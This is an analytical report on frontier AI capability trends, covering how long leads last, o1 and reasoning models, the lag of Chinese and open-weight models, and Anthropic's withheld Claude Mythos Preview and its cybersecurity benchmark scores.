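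After o1, eleven models set records in the 539 days up to Fable 5, or one every 49 days, with an average rise of 1.8 points. Someone who compared only the best model of 10 June 2025 (o3-pro, 147.5) with the best of 9 June 2026 (Fable 5, 162.5) would have seen a single jump of 15 points.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reads the record as a sign of much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller jumps. More frequent releases are enough to explain the smaller steps. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the average interval between major releases at 213 days in the years around GPT-4 and 120 days in the period that began with o1. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days. This is almost exactly the median lead, so a model now stays on top for about as long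 as the two companies take to release another.

Competition may well be why companies release models more often, since a company that waits a year loses customers. But more frequent releases do not necessarily make progress inside the companies any smoother.

A fairer test is how far each record-setter stood above the trend, since more frequent releases do not by themselves shrink that distance. GPT-4 was 3.2 points above Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models. The line reached GPT-4's level in September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, and Claude 3 Opus arrived five and a half months after that. About half of GPT-4's long lead was therefore due to its being early, and the rest to the next record coming late. OpenAI was not rushing to beat GPT-4 either. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were meant to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter.

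Of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro were the furthest above their own trend line, by about 1.6 points each, or six weeks of progress at the current pace. Some of the fall from six months to six weeks comes from the steeper line, on which GPT-4's 3.2 points would equal less than three months. The rest is consistent with the claim that competition makes jumps smaller, but it is weak evidence because each line was fitted to the same models that are being compared with it, and GPT-4 is a single case with an error range nine points wide.

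This test also leaves out the most likely jump in the record, the one to o1-mini and o1. The line for reasoning models begins with those two models, so it cannot show how far they departed from earlier ones.

### What o1 did differently

Earlier language models started their answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model first writes out long working, in which it can try an approach, notice an error and start again. Companies train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. The model can then do better on a hard question by working on it for longer, which uses more computation. Epoch AI cautions that longer working, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months, so the label "reasoning" covers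 several changes.

In September 2024, o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December, the full o1 added another 6.0 points. No other step between GPT-4 and Fable 5 was larger than 3.2 points, and these two accounted for more than a third of the total gain in that period. o1-mini was between seven and eight months ahead of the line for non-reasoning models, and o1 was nearly sixteen months ahead.

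The same models stand out much less on METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's copy of the data gives 22 minutes for o1-preview, the version of o1 that OpenAI released in September, and 39 minutes for the full o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which did not reason at length, scored 30 minutes. The error range for o1 runs from 18 to 84 minutes, so its gain could be larger, but its sixteen-month lead on the ECI does not appear on every measure of ability.

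### How quickly rivals matched it

Five other companies passed o1-preview within eight months and the full o1 within ten. The table gives the first model from each company to score higher, using Epoch AI's scores:

| Company | First above o1-preview | Days after its release | First above o1 | Days after its release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 286 |
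| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 131 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | Claude Opus 4 | 156 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 209 | Grok 4 | 204 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 228 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 220 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the first to catch up with o1-preview, by one day. Its R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and its release in January 2025 caused a sharp fall in the stock market. But OpenAI had released the full o1 34 days before R1, and o1 scored 3.0 points more. DeepSeek did not pass o1 until September.

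Even the 130-day figure depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks that were prominent in 2024 and 2025, including competition mathematics and a set of very difficult expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam. The original R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview on that combination, and DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. On METR's time horizon, the original R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview, at 27 minutes against 22.

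R1 could follow so soon partly because it added reasoning to a kind of model that several companies already had. DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, on 26 December 2024 with a score of 133.1. R1 came out 25 days later and scored 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, of which 3.3 × 10²⁴ went into the base model, so turning V3 into a reasoning model took less than a fifth of the total.

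By mid-2024, before o1 appeared, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computation while answering, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This is close to what Paul Christiano's argument predicts, since the advance was within reach of much of the field when OpenAI made it. But the advance was still large, putting OpenAI sixteen months ahead of the old trend on the ECI even though several well-funded companies were searching the same area. Competition kept OpenAI's lead short but did not divide the advance into small steps.

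### Routes to catching up

The knowledge that something can be done is the easiest thing to copy. Before o1, a laboratory considering heavy spending on reasoning had to weigh it against many other ideas that might fail. After o1, it knew that at least one version worked and roughly what the result looked like. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a detailed pseudonymous analysis (scaling01, 2026), lists this as one reason followers can progress as fast as leaders with fewer resources.

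Published research reveals some of the method, and hiring can too. Cloutier and colleagues see an early sign of where OpenAI was heading in its paper on process rewards, in which a model gets credit for each correct step and not only for the final answer. They see another in its recruitment of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI that plans ahead.

People who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Researchers who left Meta's AI group helped found the French company Mistral. Its Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, scored 118.0 on the ECI, above the 113.6 of Llama 2-70B, which Meta had released five months earlier. One example cannot show how much of the gain came from what those researchers had learned at Meta.

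Shared suppliers also spread knowledge between laboratories, though less visibly. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on chips from Nvidia, which also supplies most of DeepSeek's American rivals. Firms such as Prime Intellect offer collections of ready-made environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring that companies can use for testing or reinforcement learning. When several laboratories can obtain similar tasks, their models tend to improve at similar things. None of these sources measures how much this shortens a lead.

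Finally, a follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can use the stronger model's answers as training examples, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. Distillation carries over abilities that the leader has never described in a paper, but only once the follower has access to the leader's model.

### Why the pace changed as well

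If progress had returned to about 6 points a year after o1, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 152, but Fable 5 scored 162.5. The trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models in September 2024 and, if the older line is extended, about 18 points above it by June 2026. Roughly three quarters of the gain over the old trend therefore came from the steeper slope.

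The likely reason is that laboratories could apply the new method repeatedly, with more problems and more computation. Four months after o1, OpenAI released o3, which scored 4.4 points higher. Other laboratories then quickly copied the method, which spread the faster pace across the field. If only OpenAI had been able to train reasoning models, the same slope would have meant a growing lead for OpenAI.

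More frequent releases make each step smaller, but they don't change the rise over a year, since 14 points is the same gain whether it comes in two releases or ten. They could still distort a statistical test of this result by giving recent months more data points than earlier ones. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI therefore also drew straight lines between successive records and sampled them every day, so that months with many releases carried no extra weight, and still found an acceleration.

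The study compared how well its curves forecast later scores. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. The study fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, predicted the scores of the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. A curve that overfits the earlier data does badly on such a test.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis tested 5,000 possible dates for the break and put it in April 2024. Its 90% range ended on 19 August, several weeks before o1-preview. The early date may be a product of the method, which required the two trend lines to meet and so could represent a sudden step only as a bend some months before it. When Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizon, where o1 made a smaller step, the break fell in October 2024. The analysis estimated the new pace at 1.3 to 3.1 times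 the old one, so the acceleration is better established than its size.

The higher pace then held steady. scaling01 sees a possible second change around Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when AI agents became much more useful, but the ECI records from then until June 2026 all lie within 1.6 points of the same straight line.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Nearly all leading Chinese models had open weights and the leading American ones did not, so the gap between countries was close to the gap between open and closed models.

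The two gaps can still differ. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, available only as an online service, passed the standard version of GPT-5.2 after a little over five months. The first open-weight model to do so was Moonshot's Kimi K3, after seven months.

Estimates for Kimi K3 show how much depends on the method. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, and its lag behind the American frontier on that day was anywhere from nothing to more than half a year:

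| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark set of Cloutier and colleagues | None (scores above Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis index, between neighbouring models | 1.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, since the first better American model | 4.4 months |
| ECI, since the last weaker American record | 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

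K3's score lies between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Counting from March gives the time since the public first had a better model, but it understates Moonshot's lag because OpenAI must have had such a model internally before releasing it. Counting from February overstates the lag because GPT-5.3 Codex was weaker than K3. Trend lines avoid this problem, but they also smooth out real jumps, so they understate how good a Chinese model is when it is unusually strong for its date.

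Epoch AI's average depends on two more choices. It measures the lag every day, so the lag grows while Chinese companies release nothing new, and the average is longer than the lag on release days. It also treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which shortens some lags. Under that rule, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 came out in May 2024, fourteen months after it. According to the scores as of September 2026, no Chinese model scored higher than GPT-4 until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4.

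Estimates of the lead depend most on the mix of benchmarks. scaling01 prefers the ECI to the Artificial Analysis index because 58% of the latter is coding and agent tasks, at which K3 is strong. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but the list had no tests of cybersecurity or long documents and little hard mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro from the previous December. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

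Even the ECI may make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add a month. GPT-4 was an extreme case of a delayed release. OpenAI finished training it 218 days before releasing it, so Claude 3 Opus came out about 19 months after OpenAI had a model of that level. If leaders and followers held their models back for equally long, the lag between releases would be the same as the lag between finished models.

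It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and find that in each new era, open models take about half as long to match the era's first leading closed model. Most recently, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, compared with 8.5 months for o1-preview. But this trend rests on three eras, each with its own hand-picked benchmarks and starting model. The ECI shows no steady decline. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the first better American model by 1.1 months. The lag was 6.7 months for Kimi K2 Thinking that November, 5.2 months for Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, and 4.4 months for Kimi K3 in July.

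The gap in points grew over the same period, from 3.0 when R1 came out to 4.2 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 5.1 for Kimi K3.

Forecasts of how long followers will need to reach today's frontier give longer lags. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 6.6 to 14.4 months after its announcement that April, depending on whether the line was for one company or the whole country. In cybersecurity, the lag is already fairly long. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, compared with 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, although some of these scores come from only a few tests.

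### Distillation and chips as limits

Followers rely on access to the leader's models and to computing power, and both were in dispute in 2026. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much the distillation helped them.

scaling01 tried to estimate when it began by looking for unnatural acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies had progressed faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at the popular kinds of task in that index, or the choice to look only at the two fastest Chinese companies, and scaling01 does not trust the estimate much. The ECI gives even less support to the idea. There, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai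 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic's publicly released models.

If distillation does matter, leaders can lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models, since followers cannot collect a model's outputs before its release. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake the leader, because the examples come from a model that already exists and the follower would need to add something of its own to get ahead.

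American export rules keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with them. DeepSeek could still respond quickly to o1 because the new part of the work took little computation. Similarly, its V4 Pro of April 2026 roughly matched GPT-5 eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the training computation by Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and its range would allow the fraction to be anywhere from a half to a twentieth. Better algorithms explain part of the reduction. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a follower eight and a half months behind would need between a quarter and a third of the original computation.

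A shortage of chips limits a company's ability to run a model more than its ability to match a benchmark score. scaling01 points out that a country with a million of the latest chips can run far more copies of an equally good model, and run them faster, than one with older hardware. Those copies can serve customers or do research, but a lag measured on the ECI doesn't include this advantage.

The chip shortage would also matter more if the next advance came mainly from size. Reasoning models and agents improved without a large increase in model size, so a laboratory with a good base model and few chips could easily follow. scaling01 expected the American companies' next generation, with models rumoured to have around ten trillion parameters, to be harder to match. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model when it came out, has 2.8 trillion. A rival can learn how to train a much larger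 model from a paper or a former employee, but it still needs enough chips to train it.

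## Claude Mythos Preview, a model above the trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The model scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best, with the most striking gain in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Because criminals could use this skill to break into computers, Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start in using it to repair software.

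Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity work and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from all public use.

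Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on weaker models before releasing Mythos-class models. On 16 April it released Opus 4.7, which automatically blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests, according to *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview.

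### How far above the trend?

Anthropic first compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to eight Claude models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend at that rate. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual scatter. Anthropic published this fit with Opus 4.7, and readers discussed it under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump.

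The score for Mythos Preview has wide error bars because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also rebuilt the index as it would have looked on each earlier release date to check whether every new model seems to break the trend when it first appears. The upward bend at Mythos Preview remained, but its size varied a lot with the data and the method.

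Anthropic also reported that its trend had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models it used to divide the trend into an early and a late part. A later division spreads the same jump over fewer months, which makes the late part steeper. A one-time jump of 5.8 points, with no lasting change in pace, would make the trend look about 2.2 times as steep when measured from Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and about 3.6 times as steep when measured from Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures are close to Anthropic's, so the ratio is not evidence that the pace itself had changed.

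The larger estimate in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* comes from the steepest of these fits, in which scores rise by 15.7 points a year at first and 67.4 points a year later. Two months at the later pace produce as much progress as 8.6 months at the earlier one. Subtracting the two months that actually passed makes Mythos Preview 6.6 months early. The paper also gives scores read directly off Anthropic's chart, roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That gain of 8 points equals only six months of progress at the earlier pace, which makes Mythos Preview four months early.

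Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend are much smaller when the comparison includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, used Epoch AI's published code to estimate the model's score on the public index. The benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and Anthropic had reported gave a score of 160.4, about one month ahead of the industry's trend. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark and adding several others gave 161.5, or two months ahead. Both estimates have wide ranges, from one month behind the trend to three and a half months ahead for the first, and from about zero to four and a half months ahead for the second.

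Much of the difference arises because Anthropic had been behind. On the public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.9 in March. Mythos Preview was 5 to 6 points above Anthropic's previous best, but only 2.5 to 3.5 points above the best model anyone could buy. Between two fifths and half of Anthropic's jump brought it level with OpenAI. The industry's trend is the better comparison for judging whether one company got far ahead of everyone else, while Anthropic's own trend is more useful for finding out what had changed inside the company.

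METR's time horizon measurements could not show how large the jump was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons double every three months, the trend for early April was 19 hours, and a model five months ahead of it would have had a horizon of about 60 hours. METR didn't have enough long tasks to distinguish a 19-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. It still had this difficulty in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

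### Epoch AI's cyber index

Anthropic had withheld the model because of its cybersecurity skills, and general indices are a poor guide to those. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, using a modified version of the ECI's method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was two to three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

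The benchmarks in the index mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence of a jump there is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching in those months, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples.

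The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that its predecessors were already very good. It thinks the gain was mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. This is still useful because human experts have to check each report.

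### The sceptical reading

One of Mythos Preview's most impressive results came from an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute placed models on a simulated company network. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, and that GPT-5.5 finished the exercise in 2 of 10 attempts a few weeks later.

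A small improvement can produce this "first" because a model has to get every step right to finish. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish all 32 in about 3% of attempts, so it will most likely fail all ten. If its success rate per step rises to 96%, it will finish in about 27% of attempts. The real steps differ in difficulty, and the last four may well be the hardest, so completing 28 of 32 does not mean that Opus 4.6 was nearly as good. But the change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is weak evidence of a large jump.

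*How good is Mythos?* also combined the cybersecurity tests available in May and found Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. GPT-5.5 was 1.4 months ahead by the same method. The paper's strongest evidence was CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws in real software, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Both scores were close to those expected from the earlier trend.

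Epoch AI's figure of seven months came a month later and used better evidence. Some testers had received an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, it finished a harder exercise that no other model had completed. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the leading models. Epoch AI suspects that even CyberGym is effectively saturated, because its instructions do not make clear that a model may use only the flaw described. Two newer, unsaturated benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed large gaps.

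Sceptics have a stronger case on general ability. Mythos Preview scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of varied computer tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, it scored 86.9%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1%. Its best result on a reliable benchmark was on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead of the trend.

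| Measure | Trend used for comparison | Months early |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, steepest fit | Anthropic's models | 6.6 |
| AECI, single line up to Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's models | 5 |
| Public ECI, estimated | Leading models of all companies | 1 to 2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Leading models of all companies | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | Leading models of all companies | 1.2 |
| Cybersecurity tests available in May | Leading models of all companies | 0.75 |
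| Epoch AI's cyber index in June | Leading models of all companies | 7 |

The dates behind these estimates are also debatable. Analysts use the day of public release for other models but the day of the announcement for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's first public model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, came out 63 days later. Counting from that day would remove two months from every figure in the table and eliminate the lead on the public ECI. Counting instead from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began to use an early version of Mythos Preview, would add 42 days. But a fair comparison would then need the date of first internal use for every other model, and companies rarely publish it.

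### Was it simply a larger model?

Several signs suggest that Mythos Preview was much larger than the Opus models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) called it a "fundamentally new model class". Anthropic charged its partners five times the price of Opus 4.7, although a shortage of chips can also raise prices. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* used the memory of the chips Anthropic rents to estimate that the model might have ten trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active at a time.

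Opus 4.7's result supports this explanation. If Anthropic had discovered an improvement that worked at any model size, it could have used it in Opus 4.7, which should then also have been well above the line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz interprets the result this way and uses the gap between the two models as a rough measure of how much the extra size helped. But Anthropic may have settled on the recipe for Opus 4.7 before it could include such an improvement.

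Outsiders had also assumed that the model took a very large amount of computation to train. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed about 10²⁷ operations. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate how much computation the company's models take. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations each, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to an account of the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

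The word "most" allows exceptions, and the count may not include a model that Anthropic never released to the public. But Mythos Preview could have been large even if it stayed under the limit. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text). With 10²⁶ operations, a model with 800 billion active parameters could train on about 21 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount.

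The jump would also have needed less than ten times the usual computation. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, explained in the first section, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points on the public index. If AECI points are about the same size, a gain of 5.8 points would take about four times the effective compute that the trend would have supplied. A model that started from 2 × 10²⁵ operations would still be under 10²⁶ after that increase. McCandlish's statement therefore weakens the claim that Anthropic spent an enormous amount on one training run, but does not rule out a larger model.

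### Did AI systems help to build it?

The jump would matter more if earlier Claude models had caused it, because each new model could then help produce a bigger jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It has not published the details because it considers them commercially sensitive, but it showed more to some outside reviewers. Human research could explain the gains even if the model is larger, since learning to train a larger model well is itself a research problem.

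In the first weeks of internal use, several Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic looked more closely, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Opus 4.7 came out too early to be a good test of whether this help sped up later models. It was released 51 days after staff first got Mythos Preview. Even if the pace of progress had doubled on the first of those days, Opus 4.7 would have gained only 1.9 extra points, and it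 was 1.0 point above the trend line.

A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 on the outputs of Mythos Preview, the larger model. If so, Opus 4.7 stayed on trend partly because of Mythos Preview, and its score would be weaker evidence of the pace of ordinary research.

Models from later in the year are more informative about the pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's public and unreleased models and found that a step at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the points quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's own estimate that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. Both findings are consistent with a larger model and a faster pace contributing to the score in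 April, but neither can establish how much each contributed.

### Did Anthropic tune it to the tests?

Companies can raise benchmark scores without making a model more useful, by training it on similar tasks or by letting the answers into its training data. This is a concern for the AECI because most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own. The company sees these tests every day and may choose methods that do well on them, even without intending to. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty.

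The most suspicious result is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 of them and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4%, so at least 16.4% of the whole set is faulty. A model that solved only the sound problems could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the problems that OpenAI had called faulty. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model may have memorised some answers. Anthropic disputes that memorisation was the main reason for its gains on the SWE-bench family of tests. But its own detector gave a higher median probability of memorisation on the newer SWE-bench Pro (42%) than on SWE-bench Verified (35%), so either SWE-bench Pro had also leaked or the detector is unreliable.

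Memorisation cannot account for the whole jump. Without SWE-bench Pro, the estimated score on the public index falls by only 0.9 points. Outside testers also used problems that Anthropic could not have trained on. On one, an unpublished machine-learning task, an early version of Mythos Preview found four of the five key ideas, while Opus 4.6 found two. The simulated networks were also private. Tuning may have inflated some coding scores and perhaps the AECI, but it is a poor explanation for the gain in cybersecurity.

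A larger model size is the most likely main cause of the jump, since it fits the price, the new model class and the ordinary score of Opus 4.7. However, this evidence is indirect, and Anthropic has not published the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

### How quickly rivals matched it

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI published the scores below in June, before a refit raised Fable 5's score to 162.5. The score for Mythos Preview is the estimate from *How good is Mythos?*.

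| Model | Date in 2026 | Days from the announcement | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 33 before | 157.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (partners only) | 0 | 160.4 to 161.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 9 after | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 after | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 16 after | 161.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 51 after | 158.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 after | 161.0 |

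GPT-5.5 Pro uses more computation per answer than the standard GPT-5.5, which was about two points weaker than Mythos Preview. Customers who wanted Mythos Preview's level of ability without the extra computation had to wait for Fable 5. Anthropic's public models reached that level later than OpenAI's best model did. When it released Opus 4.8 at the end of May, Anthropic (2026) still described Mythos Preview as its most capable model.

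OpenAI took longer to catch up in exploiting software flaws. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level on Epoch AI's cyber index that the trend would have reached in early November. GPT-5.5 reached a level expected in early or mid-July, so the two models were about four months of progress apart. If OpenAI's next models were also two to three months ahead of trend, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview in August or early September, four to five months after the announcement. This is an extrapolation, and the ranges around both scores allow anything from no gap to nearly a year.

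No other company came close in the spring. Google's best score was 155.1, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta's Muse Spark, released the day after Anthropic's announcement, scored 154.6. In July, the strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still about three points short of Mythos Preview, even though Epoch AI had had time to refit the index by then. Google had passed Mythos Preview's level by October with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's general lead was therefore a little over two weeks over OpenAI and more than three months over everyone else.

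### Competition and the withheld model

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 Pro by copying Mythos Preview. Sixteen days is too short a time to train such a model, and OpenAI was not among Anthropic's named partners, so it had no evident way to collect Mythos Preview's outputs. Greenblatt had already described a coming generation of models at both companies, under the names Mythos and Spud. Anthropic's closest rival was evidently capable of the same general advance, which fits Christiano's argument that several developers make valuable improvements at about the same time.

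The case supports that argument less well for particular skills. OpenAI was working on a similar general model and had a commercial interest in cybersecurity, yet it was probably months behind at exploiting flaws. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If so, a modest lead in general ability can produce a much larger lead in a skill that neither company was mainly trying to improve.

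The speed of the catch-up also depended on one company, OpenAI. If OpenAI had finished its model three months later, Anthropic would have held the most capable model for at least that long, and the same release would look like evidence of a large and lasting lead. Five other companies matched the first reasoning model, o1-preview, within eight months. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview almost at once, but the rest of the field needed much longer, perhaps because imitating a larger model takes more chips than imitating a new training method.

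Withholding the model made the jump look smaller to people who follow public releases. They saw the best available score rise by a little over three points, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and Mythos Preview never appears in the record of who was ahead. A close rival also shortened the head start that Anthropic's caution gave its partners. They had 16 days before the public could buy a model of similar general ability, though probably some months before anyone outside the programme could match the April version at exploiting flaws.

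By December 2026, Anthropic again had an unreleased model, finished in November, that scored well above Fable 5.2, its best public model. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November, so the two companies' unreleased models may again be closer to each other in capability than either is to the best public models.

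## OpenAI's mathematics results from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased model. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

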